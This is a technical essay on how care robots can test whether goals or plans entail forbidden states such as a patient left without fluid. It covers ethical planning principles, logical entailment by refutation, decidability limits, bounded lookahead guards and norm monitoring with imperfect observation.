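The action-based, or deontological, principle permits the plan because moving the patient is not bad in itself. The do-no-harm principle rejects it because she would still have fluid if the robot had left her in bed. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle rejects harm only when it is a means to the goal. To test this, the program deletes the harmful effect from the actions and checks whether the plan still reaches the goal. The patient would be in the chair whether or not she lost her fluid, so W is a side effect and this principle permits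 the plan. In the water-deprivation experiment by Watso and colleagues, however, going without water was the means, because the researchers wanted to measure its effects.

The principle of double effect has five conditions, and the plan meets them all:

1. No action in the plan is bad in itself. Moving her has a value of 0.
2. At least one fact in the goal is good. Being in the chair has a value of +3.
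3. No fact in the goal is bad. W is not part of the goal.
4. No harm is a means to the goal.
5. The final state has a positive total value. Here it is 3 − 2 = +1.

If the designer changed the value of W to −4, the plan would fail the fifth condition. Double effect therefore forbids W only if the designer gives it a value so low that nothing can outweigh it.

Two more of Lindner and colleagues' principles apply to inaction. The utilitarian principle permits a plan only if no reachable state has a higher total value than the plan's final state. The Asimovian principle rejects a plan if its final state contains a harm that another plan would have avoided. The table compares all six principles on the move to the chair and on doing nothing for the patient the robot found without fluid.

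| Principle | Move her to the chair | Do nothing for a patient found without fluid | Complexity of checking a plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | permissible | permissible | linear in the plan's length |
| Do no harm | impermissible | permissible | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | permissible | permissible | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
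| Utilitarian | permissible | impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete means the check is as hard, in the worst case, as deciding whether a planning problem has any solution. The utilitarian and Asimovian principles are this hard to check because the program has to examine every other plan the robot could have followed, not just shortened versions of the plan being checked.

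The Asimovian principle comes closest to a workable version of "W must never hold". It obliges the robot to give water to a patient it finds without fluid. If she is nil by mouth and has no drip, no plan can make W false, so W doesn't count against any plan and the robot can do its other work. To handle the patient who refuses water, the model must make her agreement a precondition of "give water". W is then unavoidable once she refuses, and doing nothing is permissible. Without that precondition, the principle would require the robot to give her water against her will.

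### The pain-medication dilemma

Because the Asimovian principle applies to each harm separately, it can rule out every option. In an example from Scheutz and Malle, a patient wakes in severe pain while her robot cannot reach the supervisor who must approve medication. Suppose the designer treats both "in pain" and "medicated without permission" as harmful facts. The principle then forbids doing nothing, because medication would have relieved her pain, and it forbids medicating her without permission, because the robot could have avoided that harm by doing nothing.

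Under the principle of double effect, whether the robot may give medication without permission depends on how the designer records the breach, so the designer settles the dilemma in advance, perhaps without noticing. If the designer records the act as bad in itself, the principle's first condition rules it out. If the designer records the act as neutral and the breach as a bad fact in the final state, the robot may give the medication as long as the relief outweighs the breach, because the breach isn't what relieves the pain.

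The dilemma also depends on an inherited state, since the patient was in pain before the robot did anything. If the robot's only rules were not to cause pain and not to give medication without permission, it could obey both by doing nothing. The conflict arises because people also expect the robot to end pain it did not cause.

Scheutz and Malle argue that the robot can drop an obligation it is unable to meet. This works if the rule is a duty to ask first. But if the rule is "never give medication without permission", the robot can obey it by giving none, so the argument doesn't lift the ban. The robot would need some other reason to treat the pain as worse than breaking the rule, and the Action Manager leaves that judgement to its moral reasoner.

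Even rules against causing harm can conflict when the world can change without the robot acting. Scheutz and Malle later warned that robots will face situations where neither acting nor doing nothing can prevent harm. They describe an autonomous car whose sensors detect a pedestrian too late because a parked truck blocked their view. Braking would not avoid the collision, and swerving right would not save the pedestrian either, because the car would bounce off the parked cars. Weld and Etzioni's robot can always safely do nothing, but only because nothing in its world changes unless the robot changes it.

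### The robot's sphere of responsibility

*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) objects that "do no harm" means little until designers have settled the robot's "sphere of responsibility", the harms it is responsible for. This sphere depends on the robot's task, abilities and surroundings, and is hard to fix in advance. An elder-care robot that can't climb stairs is not responsible for preventing accidents upstairs, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can tell that one has happened.

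Designers also can't ignore what the robot fails to do. Hutler and colleagues argue that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge in a wound has caused the infection that follows, not just allowed it, because removing the sponge was part of its task. By the same reasoning, a robot whose job is to bring a patient water causes W if it stops doing so. They also note that a robot may not be responsible when a competent adult takes a risk with her own health, which would cover many patients who refuse a drink.

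A program can work out some of what a robot is responsible for. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, define several kinds of causal responsibility, using the example of a robot that looks after a plant. The robot is actively responsible for an outcome if its strategy guarantees the outcome whatever the weather, and the outcome was not inevitable. It is passively responsible if a different strategy would have prevented the outcome in the weather that actually occurred. For example, the robot is passively responsible if the plant dies because no rain fell and the robot never watered it.

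Passive responsibility can be unfair. Suppose the plant needs water exactly once, the robot waters it in the morning, and it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the overwatering, though it couldn't have known about the rain. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define inexcusable passive responsibility, which also requires that the strategy that would have prevented the overwatering would have done at least as well in any weather. A robot can always avoid inexcusable responsibility by following a best-effort strategy, which is one where no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

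This suggests replacing "W must never hold" with "make a best effort to keep W false", which a robot can always satisfy. But for the patient found without fluid, if the outcome to avoid is "W is true at some point", it has already happened. Every strategy then fails equally, so all of them count as best effort, including doing nothing. The designer would have to ask for W to be false at the end instead. Checking a strategy for inexcusable responsibility can also be slow, because in the worst case the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula for the outcome.

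Agents can also share responsibility. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) adds contributive responsibility, which roughly means belonging to a group that together brings about the outcome. If a nurse takes out the drip while the robot clears away the patient's drinks, both have contributed to W. The paper shows that agents that choose plans to minimise the responsibility they might incur can often prevent a bad outcome, even in some cases where they can't communicate and none of them could prevent it alone.

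A robot may have been able to prevent a forbidden condition without having had a duty to prevent it. *AUDITA* ties its variables for missing actions to duties, so that a failure to act can count as a cause where someone had a duty to act. A designer can likewise write down the robot's duties for each forbidden condition. For W, these might be not to bring it about, to offer water to a patient who is without fluid and allowed to drink, and to call a nurse if the patient refuses water or can't have any. The robot could meet the last duty for all three patients if it has a way to call a nurse. Writing down these duties takes more work than writing the single formula W, but a list of forbidden actions would not avoid that work, because it would not specify what the robot must do for a patient it finds without fluid.

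## Testing whether a goal entails a forbidden state

The robot has to recognise a goal that would bring about W (the patient is without fluid), whatever duties a designer attaches to W. In Scheutz and Malle's extension, the Action Manager first looks for the goal in the set of impermissible states. This lookup compares formulas as written, so an entry for W matches only the goal W. The lookup misses N ∧ ¬L (nil by mouth with the drip disconnected) and even ¬D ∧ ¬L (not drinking and no drip), which is how the domain rules define W.

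Adding those two formulas to the set would not help much, because there are endless ways to write the same goal. Entailment depends only on which states satisfy the goal, not on its wording.

### Three verdicts

Let T be the domain rules, G the goal and F a forbidden condition. If the goal is consistent with the rules, the test has three possible results:

| T and G together entail | F is true in | The robot should |
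| --- | --- | --- |
| F | every state that satisfies the goal | refuse the goal |
| ¬F | no state that satisfies the goal | accept it, as far as F is concerned |
| neither | some of those states but not others | plan for G ∧ ¬F |

*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) draws the same distinction. It studies planning over knowledge graphs, which are networks of stated facts with general rules attached, and classifies statements as entailed, contradicted or unknown.

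Scheutz and Malle describe only a check of whether the goal implies a forbidden state. A program that returns only yes or no for this check will treat an undecided goal as safe. For example, three possible states satisfy the goal ¬L, and the patient is without fluid in two of them, but the program still returns "no" because ¬L does not entail W.

Most goals in the hydration example are undecided. If two goals count as the same when the same states satisfy them, the six possible states allow 2⁶ = 64 different goals. No state satisfies one of these. Of the other 63, 3 entail W, 15 entail ¬W and 45 entail neither.

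For an undecided goal, the robot plans for G ∧ ¬F instead of G alone. The goal ¬L becomes ¬L ∧ ¬W, which is equivalent to ¬L ∧ D by the definition of W. If the patient is allowed to drink, the robot can give her water and then disconnect the drip. If she is nil by mouth, the planner finds no plan, because this robot has no action that ends a fast.

The planner would also fail on a goal that entails F, since no state satisfies G ∧ ¬F. The entailment test is still worth running first because it identifies goals that no plan, starting state or robot could achieve without F being true. Other planning failures might be fixable, for example by using a robot with more abilities or having a nurse end the fast.

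### Testing by refutation

With four letters, a person can check every state by hand. Fifty yes-or-no facts have more than a quadrillion combinations, so programs usually look for a contradiction instead. They assume that the robot reaches the goal and the forbidden condition is false, and then try to show that this is impossible:

G entails F exactly when T, G and ¬F are jointly unsatisfiable.

This follows from the definition of entailment, because a state that satisfied T, G and ¬F would be an exception.

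To run the test, a program first rewrites the rules as clauses, which are statements joined by "or" (∨). The hydration rules give four:

| Clause | Comes from |
| --- | --- |
| ¬N ∨ ¬D | N → ¬D |
| D ∨ L ∨ W | (¬D ∧ ¬L) → W |
| ¬W ∨ ¬D | W → ¬D |
| ¬W ∨ ¬L | W → ¬L |

For the goal N ∧ ¬L, the program adds the clauses N and ¬L, and the assumption ¬W, which it tries to refute. It then combines clauses using the rule that if "A or B" is true and A is false, B must be true.

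1. N and ¬N ∨ ¬D give ¬D. She is fasting, so she is not drinking.
2. ¬D and D ∨ L ∨ W give L ∨ W. Either a drip is connected or she is without fluid.
3. ¬L and L ∨ W give W. No drip is connected, so she is without fluid.
4. W contradicts the assumption ¬W.

The goal therefore entails W, and the robot should refuse it. The refutation used five clauses: N, ¬L, ¬W, ¬N ∨ ¬D and D ∨ L ∨ W. They form an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that can't all be met together. The robot can use them to explain its refusal, for example by telling the nurse that a patient who is nil by mouth can't drink and so needs a drip.

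Suppose the goal is N alone. The program again derives ¬D and then L ∨ W. Assuming ¬W then gives L without contradiction. The patient could be fasting with a drip, so N does not entail W. To test whether N entails ¬W, the program assumes W instead. This gives ¬D and ¬L, which are consistent with N because she could also be fasting without a drip. N therefore does not entail ¬W either, and the goal is undecided.

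The failed refutation derived L from N and ¬W, so a drip is connected in every acceptable state that satisfies the goal. This robot can't connect one, so it can start the fast only if the patient already has a drip, and the drip has to stay in.

Sharafi and Shahbazi use the same step to find explanations. To explain a statement, their program assumes its negation, collects the new statements that follow, and negates each one. Each result, added to what the program already knew, entails the original statement. Here, the program would assume ¬W alongside N, derive L, and return ¬L. Disconnecting the drip would turn the undecided goal N into a forbidden one. A robot could use this method to warn a nurse about a goal before she extends it.

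For the goal D, the clause ¬W ∨ ¬D gives ¬W. Assuming W would lead to a contradiction, so the goal is safe with respect to W, though it may still be harmful in some other way. The result also applies only to the moment when the robot reaches the goal, so the plan needs a separate check for harm before or after that.

The test thus comes down to whether the goal can be met with W false and whether it can be met with W true:

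| Goal | Can be met with W false | Can be met with W true | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N ∧ ¬L | no | yes | refuse |
| N | yes | yes | undecided |
| D | yes | no | safe with respect to W |
| N ∧ D | no | no | the goal contradicts the rules |

Programs that answer such questions are called reasoners. Sharafi and Shahbazi ran their tools on five of them and got identical results. Keeping a reasoner running and updating its facts should be faster than starting again for every goal, but when they tested modes built for this, some answers were wrong after they removed facts.

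### Goals that contradict the rules

The goal N ∧ D requires a patient to be both nil by mouth and drinking, which the rule N → ¬D excludes. No state satisfies both the goal and the rules, so every condition is trivially true in every such state, and the goal entails both W and ¬W.

A program that tests for W first would refuse this goal and report that it leaves the patient without fluid, while one that tests for ¬W first would declare the goal safe. To avoid both mistakes, the program should check that T and G are consistent before it tests anything else. Sharafi and Shahbazi build this check into their system, so it never tests what an inconsistent set of statements entails.

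Contradictory records would be worse than a contradictory goal, because they would make every goal entail everything. This would happen if the robot took facts about the patient from two files, one listing her as having a feeding tube and the other as not having one. The program should therefore check the rules and recorded facts for consistency before adding any goal.

Sharafi and Shahbazi also determine what an inconsistent set of statements is about by checking what its consistent parts entail. In N ∧ D, D entails ¬W, and N entails neither W nor ¬W. No consistent part entails W, so the robot should not give dehydration as its reason for rejecting the goal. It should instead tell the nurse that her two requests contradict each other.

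### Testing forbidden conditions together

Suppose the patient is at risk of fluid overload, meaning that her body can't get rid of extra fluid quickly enough. Call this fact O, and let X mean that she has too much fluid. Under the crude rule L ∧ O → X, a drip overloads any patient who is at risk. The designer forbids X as well as W.

A nurse now asks for this patient to be nil by mouth. The program tests the two forbidden conditions separately, with O as a known fact:

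- N does not entail W, because she could have a drip.
- N does not entail X, because she could have no drip.

The verdicts on W and X are both "undecided", but no acceptable state exists, because she has too much fluid with the drip in and none with it out. The goal entails W ∨ X without entailing either one.

The program can catch this by assuming both forbidden conditions are false. N gives ¬D, then ¬D and ¬W give L, and L and O give X, which contradicts ¬X. In general, for forbidden conditions F₁ to Fₙ, the robot should refuse a goal if T, G, ¬F₁, ..., ¬Fₙ are jointly unsatisfiable. Otherwise, it plans for the goal with all the forbidden conditions false.

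Testing a goal against all the forbidden states together is safer than testing them one at a time, and it takes fewer tests. Scheutz and Malle write that the Action Manager must check whether the goal implies "any of the impermissible states", which a programmer could easily read as an instruction to test each state separately. Ten forbidden conditions can be combined in 1,023 ways, and a goal might entail the disjunction of any of these combinations. Testing whether the goal entails the disjunction of all ten covers every combination, because a goal that entails "W or X" also entails any longer list of alternatives that includes W and X.

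Such a refusal may reflect a gap in the robot's model rather than a real dilemma. A nurse might run the drip slowly, which gives the patient fluid without overloading her. The robot's model includes only "connected" and "not connected", so it can't represent a slow drip.

### Which facts can be premises

The overload example used O, a fact about one patient, alongside the general rules. The test is about the state in which the robot achieves the goal, and many present facts may have changed by then. The premises therefore shouldn't include everything the robot knows about the patient, even though more premises settle more goals.

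Using a fact that might change as a premise can make a harmful goal look safe. Suppose a patient is drinking and has a drip, and the goal is for her to be nil by mouth and in the chair. The drip line doesn't reach the chair, so moving her there disconnects it, and once the fast starts she is without fluid (W). If the program adds the present fact that she has a drip (L), the goal entails ¬W, so the robot goes ahead without planning to avoid W. Without L as a premise, the goal is undecided, and the planner would look for a way to keep W false and find none.

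The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a patient is allowed to drink but isn't drinking, and the goal is ¬L. If the program adds the present fact ¬D, the goal entails W and the robot refuses, even though it could have given her water first.

The premises should therefore include only facts that no action can change. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions about the effects of actions, separates these static properties from facts that actions change directly or indirectly. In one of its domains, a robot moves between places, and the connections between places are static.

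Static properties can be premises. A program can find most of them by searching the action descriptions for features that never appear as effects, but that search would also wrongly include W, because actions change it only indirectly. For a derived feature, the program has to check everything the feature depends on.

This requirement can be relaxed slightly. The robot can start a fast but can't end one, so if N is true now and nobody else intervenes, N will still be true when the robot reaches its goal. With N as a premise, the goal ¬L entails W, and the robot can refuse without searching for a plan. The robot can't use this premise if a nurse might end the fast or if the designer gives the robot an action that ends it. The program should recompute its list of fixed facts whenever the set of actions changes.

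### The ramification problem

An action description rarely lists everything the action brings about. Working out which other facts must change as indirect effects, such as W when the drip comes out, is called the ramification problem. Winslett, in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, presents it as the counterpart of the frame problem, which is to work out which facts stay true when someone acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved the technical version of the problem, though a full solution also has to handle indirect effects.

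*Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives an example of a long chain of indirect effects. Someone flips a switch and a light goes out. A person in the dark room walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, the set implodes, and the fire alarm goes off. A description of flipping a switch would not normally list the fire alarm among its effects.

Listing every effect is impractical even in small systems. Thielscher considers a switch that belongs to *n* circuits, each with its own bulb and a second switch. Describing all the shared switch's effects would take 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, one for each combination of switch positions. For ten circuits, that is 2,048 laws, and adding one new dependency could mean rewriting them all. It is much easier to write down how each bulb depends on its switches and let a program derive the effects.

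The term "ramification" originally had a meaning closer to Scheutz and Malle's problem. Thielscher traces it to a thesis by Finger, who used it for the logical consequences of a planner's goal. Finger wanted to use these consequences to narrow the search for a plan, while Scheutz and Malle need to compare them with a list of forbidden states.

Testing a goal is easier than predicting an action's effects, because it doesn't require knowing what causes what. Thielscher shows why prediction needs this knowledge with the example of a light that is on exactly when two switches are both closed. Switch 2 is closed, switch 1 is open and the light is off. If someone closes switch 1, the light should come on. But the rule, which is true in every state, would also be satisfied if the light stayed off and switch 2 sprang open, so it doesn't determine which of the two happens.

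The hydration rules have the same gap. When the robot disconnects the drip of a patient who isn't drinking, the rule W ↔ (¬D ∧ ¬L) requires something else to change. She could now be without fluid (W), or she could have started drinking (D). Classical planners exclude the second possibility because they treat W, but not D, as a derived feature. Thielscher instead states the causal direction explicitly, as in "disconnecting the drip causes W if she is not drinking". A program applies the action's direct effects first, then these statements one at a time until the state satisfies all the rules.

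None of this affects the goal test. A patient who is nil by mouth and has no drip is without fluid, however she came to be that way.

Some rules do not determine any effect. If someone gives water to a fasting patient, N and D are both true for a moment, which breaks the rule N → ¬D. Either the fast is over or the robot should never have given the water, and the rule is consistent with both answers. Sharafi and Shahbazi argue that choosing between them is a matter of policy, which can't be derived from the rules. In the hydration example, the designer has made the choice by giving "give water" the precondition ¬N.

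### When a rule is missing

If a designer leaves out a rule, the test's output usually doesn't show it. Without N → ¬D, the goal N ∧ ¬L is undecided instead of forbidden. The program correctly gives the same verdict for N, so a reader can't tell from the verdict that a rule is missing.

The outcome depends on which rule is missing. If it is N → ¬D, the planner acts as a second safeguard. It searches for a plan to reach N ∧ ¬L ∧ ¬W, which would require a fasting patient who drinks. None of the robot's actions can produce this state, because starting a fast makes D false and giving water requires ¬N. The planner therefore finds no plan, and the patient's drip stays in place.

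If the missing rule is the one that defines W, the program can't derive W from anything, and the planner doesn't detect that W becomes true when the drip comes out. The robot would disconnect a fasting patient's drip even after checking both the goal and the plan.

Long chains of rules are especially fragile because one missing rule breaks them. Handa and colleagues use a domain of toy blocks in which a block is stable if it is clear and on the table, and clear if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a designer forbids block A from being unstable, and someone sets the goal "B is on A". The goal entails that A is not clear, and so not stable. If either rule is missing, the goal passes the test. Some of the benchmark's questions involve chains of up to four such dependencies.

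An incomplete set of correct rules can let a harmful goal through, but it never makes the robot refuse a goal that it should accept, because adding a rule can never cancel an entailment. A rule that is too general can cause a needless refusal. With such a rule, for example, the robot would refuse N ∧ ¬L for a patient with a feeding tube, even though she is getting enough fluid.

Such a rule is easy to correct if W appears only in its own definition, because the designer can add the tube there without changing the action descriptions. Sharafi and Shahbazi prove that designers using their system can add new definitions without changing any action, as long as no action directly adds or removes a defined fact. Designers still have to realise that a definition is needed, and whether they do depends on where the rules come from.

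Language models can also be used to predict indirect effects, but early results were poor. Handa and colleagues gave the models descriptions that stated the dependencies, so the models only had to apply them. On questions involving these dependencies, GPT-4o got none right and o1-preview got 18.4%. *ProRAC* (2025) reports a similar weakness in later models, which sometimes updated only some of the objects when an action affected several at once. These scores are too old to show what current models can do. Unlike a refutation, which is a proof that anyone can check step by step, a model's answer is only a prediction, however well the model performs.

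### What DIARC checked

In 2015, Scheutz and colleagues presented a first version of their system at RO-MAN, a conference on human-robot interaction. They wrote that it could detect "(some) norm violations".

*An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, a later paper by Jackson, Li and colleagues, gives a better idea of what "some" covered. It describes what DIARC's Goal Manager could do before they connected DIARC to a new task planner. A designer could list actions and states to forbid, and the Goal Manager then ruled out every listed action and any other action "known to directly cause a forbidden state". They call this "rudimentary" moral reasoning and cite the 2015 paper for it.

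Such a check would not protect the patient on the drip, because W is only an indirect effect of disconnecting the drip. Scheutz and Malle had called for an entailment test a year before the RO-MAN paper, but as far as this description shows, DIARC did not yet have one.

Jackson and colleagues also report that the bans on actions applied in every context. Scheutz and Malle had intended the set of banned actions to change from one script to the next, but the robot could not continuously perceive its context. This also made context-dependent bans on states impractical.

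The later check in the architecture overview by Scheutz and colleagues covers any action that would lead to a forbidden state, but their account of how actions are carried out does not explain how the robot identifies such actions.

The planner that Jackson and colleagues added goes further, because it looks for violations anywhere in a plan. They write a prohibition as "in context C, x is forbidden", where x can be a state or an action. The planner translates it into the constraint that C and x are never both true at any step *k*:

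∀k, ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ x⟨k⟩)

The planner combines these constraints with the goal and the action descriptions in one formula and passes it to a solver. If the solver can satisfy the formula, the solution is a plan that obeys every prohibition. If it can't, the planner returns an unsatisfiable core.

The researchers tested this with a robot that had to report who was in a room. The robot has to make a noise to get people's attention, then take a picture, and then report the occupants. Taking pictures in the washroom was forbidden. In the corridor, the lab and the study room, the planner returned the three actions in order. In the washroom, it returned a core showing that taking a picture was incompatible with being there. The test used recorded sensor data, and the robot planned the actions without carrying them out.

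A test of the goal alone would not have found this conflict. "The occupants have been reported" does not imply that anyone took a picture, since a person could look around the room and report who was there. This robot needs a picture only because it has no other way to do the job. The goal is therefore undecided, and the conflict appears only when the planner searches for a plan.

The same planner could enforce "W is never true" at every step. But the planner too depends on what the designer has written down. If its description of the ward doesn't connect W with the drip, it will return a plan that disconnects a fasting patient.

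## When the test cannot be settled: limits of proof and of observation

Every test in the hydration example finishes within a few steps, but Scheutz and Malle warned that if the goal does not imply any of the impermissible states, "the reasoning process might not terminate". They concluded that the robot needs some bound on its reasoning, but that it was unclear how best to set one.

Whether the reasoning can run forever depends on the logic. Letters such as N and W belong to propositional logic, where each letter stands for a whole statement and a test can always finish. Scheutz and Malle use the notation of first-order logic, in which formulas such as inPain(H) apply a property to an individual. First-order logic can also express rules about every individual, or about some unnamed individual.

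### A search that never ends

Suppose the designer adds the first-order rule that every nurse has a nurse who covers her breaks. The goal is for a nurse called Ada to be at the bedside, and the program tests whether this entails W (the patient is without fluid) by assuming ¬W and looking for a contradiction. By the new rule, some nurse covers for Ada, and the program labels her cover(Ada). She needs a covering nurse too, so the program adds cover(cover(Ada)), then cover(cover(cover(Ada))), and so on. None of these additions contradicts ¬W. A person sees at once that the chain has nothing to do with fluids, but a program that only derives consequences will keep extending it forever.

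A cleverer program could recognise this loop, but no program can recognise every such case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure correctly decides, for all first-order formulas, whether one entails another. If the goal entails W, a finite proof exists, and a program that tries all possible proofs from shortest to longest will eventually find it. Otherwise, the program may run forever without giving an answer.

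Running several searches side by side settles more goals. One search looks for a proof of W and another for a proof of ¬W, so the robot also gets an answer for goals that are safe with respect to W. Two more look for examples with finitely many individuals in which the robot has reached the goal, one where W is false and one where W is true. If both examples exist, the goal is undecided. Both are easy to find here, because Ada and one colleague can cover for each other whether or not the patient has fluid.

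For some goals, none of the four searches finds an answer. Suppose the rule requires each nurse's cover to be more senior than she is. No finite staff can satisfy it, because nobody outranks the most senior nurse. An infinite staff could, and in first-order logic that is enough to prevent a proof of either W or ¬W. All four searches would then run forever, and the designer would have no other sign of having made a mistake.

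### What restrictions buy

The simplest remedy is to list the individuals. If the ward has six nurses, the first rule about cover becomes six statements, such as "Ben, Carla, Dev, Eve or Finn covers for Ada". Each statement joins facts that are either true or false, so the problem is propositional. The number of states is finite, so a program that checks them all must finish. But on a ward with 20 patients, 10 drips and 6 nurses, a rule that links a patient, a drip and a nurse becomes 20 × 10 × 6 = 1,200 statements. The designer also has to update the list whenever somebody joins the staff.

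A classical planner already needs such a list, because its states give values to a fixed set of features. If the goal, the domain rules and the forbidden conditions use only those features, a properly written entailment test will always finish. Scheutz and Malle's warning therefore applies to robots that reason in a richer logic than a classical planner uses.

The test may still take too long. Propositional entailment is co-NP-complete, like the do-no-harm check. An exception is a single state, so it is quick to verify once found. But every known method for proving that there are no exceptions takes exponential time in the worst case. Solvers are usually much faster than that, but a designer can't rely on this for every goal.

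Horn rules remove this risk. A Horn rule has the form "if these facts are true, then that fact is true" or "these facts can't all be true together". Written as a clause, it contains at most one letter without a "not". To test a goal, the program starts with the goal's facts, applies any rule whose conditions it has established, and stops when nothing new follows. It applies each rule at most once, so the time grows linearly with the total length of the rules.

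One of the four hydration clauses is not Horn. D ∨ L ∨ W (she is drinking, or a drip is connected, or she is without fluid) contains three letters without a "not", so it gives the program alternatives to explore instead of a fact to add. This is only an accident of naming. Let D′ mean that the patient is not drinking, and L′ that no drip is connected:

| Original clause | With D′ and L′ | As a rule |
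| --- | --- | --- |
| ¬N ∨ ¬D | ¬N ∨ D′ | N → D′ |
| D ∨ L ∨ W | ¬D′ ∨ ¬L′ ∨ W | (D′ ∧ L′) → W |
| ¬W ∨ ¬D | ¬W ∨ D′ | W → D′ |
| ¬W ∨ ¬L | ¬W ∨ L′ | W → L′ |

All four clauses are now Horn. The goal N ∧ ¬L (nil by mouth with the drip disconnected) becomes N ∧ L′. The first rule gives D′ and the second gives W, so the robot refuses. The program derives D′ from N alone and then stops, so N does not entail W.

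Renaming doesn't always work. Suppose the designer corrects the definition of W to allow for feeding tubes, and adds the rule that no patient has a drip and a feeding tube at the same time. No matter which letters the designer then replaces with their negations, at least one clause still has two letters without a "not". The test still finishes, but it is no longer guaranteed to run in linear time.

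### When the time runs out

A robot with a patient waiting needs a limit on the test, such as two seconds or three rule applications. If the test reaches this limit before finishing, the result is "unknown", because the program has established nothing. The result "undecided" means that the program has found both forbidden and acceptable states that satisfy the goal.

A robot that refuses every unknown goal will turn down harmless work. For example, if its rules include the one about nurses' cover and it runs only the simple proof search, the search will time out when testing the goal of opening the curtains, and the robot will leave them closed.

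A robot that proceeds when the test returns "unknown" will miss forbidden states that take many steps to derive. Suppose patients on the afternoon surgery list are nil by mouth, the drip line doesn't reach the chair, and the goal is for a patient to be on the list and in the chair. Deriving W takes four rule applications: she is nil by mouth, she has no drip, she is not drinking, and so she is without fluid. If the program is limited to three, it returns "unknown" and the robot goes ahead.

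A limit of four would catch this goal, but in first-order logic no limit catches every harmful goal. For any fixed set of goals, a long enough limit lets the test finish on every goal that entails W, but no program can calculate how long is enough. If one could, it could search that far and then stop, so the test would always finish, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

When the entailment test returns unknown, it is better to treat the goal as undecided and plan for it with W false than to refuse it or proceed. A planner that computes W in every state it considers can catch harm that the test had no time to derive. If the goal does entail W, the planner will find no plan, so the time-out wastes effort but does not reduce safety. If the planner also runs out of time, the robot has no plan and should leave the goal alone and ask a nurse.

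### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study a different bound, the number of steps a program looks ahead before it allows the next step. The program, called a guard, takes everything that has happened so far and returns the states that the agents may move to next. Ideally, it prevents every violation, permits everything that complies, and always leaves at least one step open.

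In one of their examples, a system can take either of two paths from its starting state. One stays safe forever, and the other leads unavoidably to a forbidden state after three steps. A guard that looks three steps ahead blocks the first step down the unsafe path. A guard that looks only two steps ahead allows that step, and then cannot permit any further step because every continuation leads to the forbidden state. A hospital robot would be in a similar position if it wheeled a patient into a lift with a nearly empty drip bag, and her fluid would run out whether it went on or waited.

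The guard can check only part of the future, so Alechina and colleagues had to choose how it should treat an incomplete view. They made it pessimistic, so it allows a step only if the part it can check definitely satisfies its condition. They note that a program for detecting violations should instead be optimistic, reporting a violation only if one has happened or is bound to happen. The same inconclusive check can therefore justify both refusing to permit a step and not reporting a violation. A robot choosing its own goals needs permission to pursue them, so the pessimistic reading suits it.

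For a condition that must always hold, such as ¬W, the guard never needs to look further ahead than the number of states. A path that stays safe forever in a finite system must revisit a state by then. This can still be a long way, so Alechina and colleagues also describe how to do the work in advance:

1. List the states that violate the condition.
2. Add every state from which all possible steps lead to a state on the list.
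3. Repeat until the list stops growing.

The guard then needs only one step of lookahead to check whether the next state is on the list. The time needed to prepare the list grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of possible steps between them. Preparing it is trivial for the six hydration states but infeasible for the quadrillion states that fifty facts allow. One step of lookahead is also enough without a list if the system can always stay in its current state and a safe course exists from the start. This explains why the single-step bans from regression work in the hydration example, where nothing changes unless the robot acts.

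Duties without a deadline are harder to enforce. If the robot must offer a patient water at some point, no single delay breaks the duty, and the robot could put it off forever. A guard can force the offer within a certain number of steps, but this also forbids later offers that would have complied, so the designer might as well state a deadline.

Bounded lookahead limits how much a program must work out before the robot acts, which brings it closer to what Scheutz and Malle asked for than anything they could cite in 2014. It does not solve non-termination in first-order logic, because Alechina and colleagues assume a finite set of states. In that setting a program could in principle answer every such question, and they limit only how much computation this takes.

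### What a monitor can and cannot see

The possible remedy Scheutz and Malle did cite is an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014). It deals with rules that a monitor can't fully check because it can't see enough.

They work with conditional norms. Each has a condition that brings it into force, something it requires or forbids, a deadline, and a sanction. The norm then stays in force until an agent obeys or violates it, even if the condition stops being true. An agent violates a prohibition if the forbidden thing becomes true before the deadline, and obeys it if the deadline comes first. For a robot's duty to offer water, the condition is that the patient is without fluid and allowed to drink, the requirement is that the robot has offered water, and the deadline might be ten minutes later.

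If a monitor sees everything, checking such a norm is easy. It goes through the states once, in order, and stores a single bit that records whether the norm is in force. An imperfect monitor can ask only certain yes-or-no questions about each state. Two courses of events look the same to it if they give the same answers at every step, and its verdict depends on the whole group that it can't tell apart:

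- violated, if every course of events in the group violates the norm;
- obeyed, if none does;
- undetermined ("undefined" in the paper), if some do and others don't.

The paper's example is a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour between positions 1 and 3. A car passes position 2 at 60, 70 or 80, and a speed camera detects only whether it is going faster than 70. The verdict is "violated" at 80. It is "undetermined" at 60 and 70 because the camera gives the same reading for both, so the camera can never confirm that a driver has kept to the limit.

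These verdicts have the same structure as those of the goal test, but more computing time would not settle a case where the camera lacks an observation.

Alechina and colleagues therefore change the norm to one that the monitor can check. They take every combination of answers the monitor could receive and use the domain rules to work out which states fit each one. For a condition φ, this gives two replacements:

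- The inner approximation, φ⁻, covers the combinations where φ is true in every state that fits. If φ⁻ is true, φ is certainly true.
- The outer approximation, φ⁺, covers the combinations where φ is true in at least one state that fits. If φ⁺ is false, φ is certainly false.

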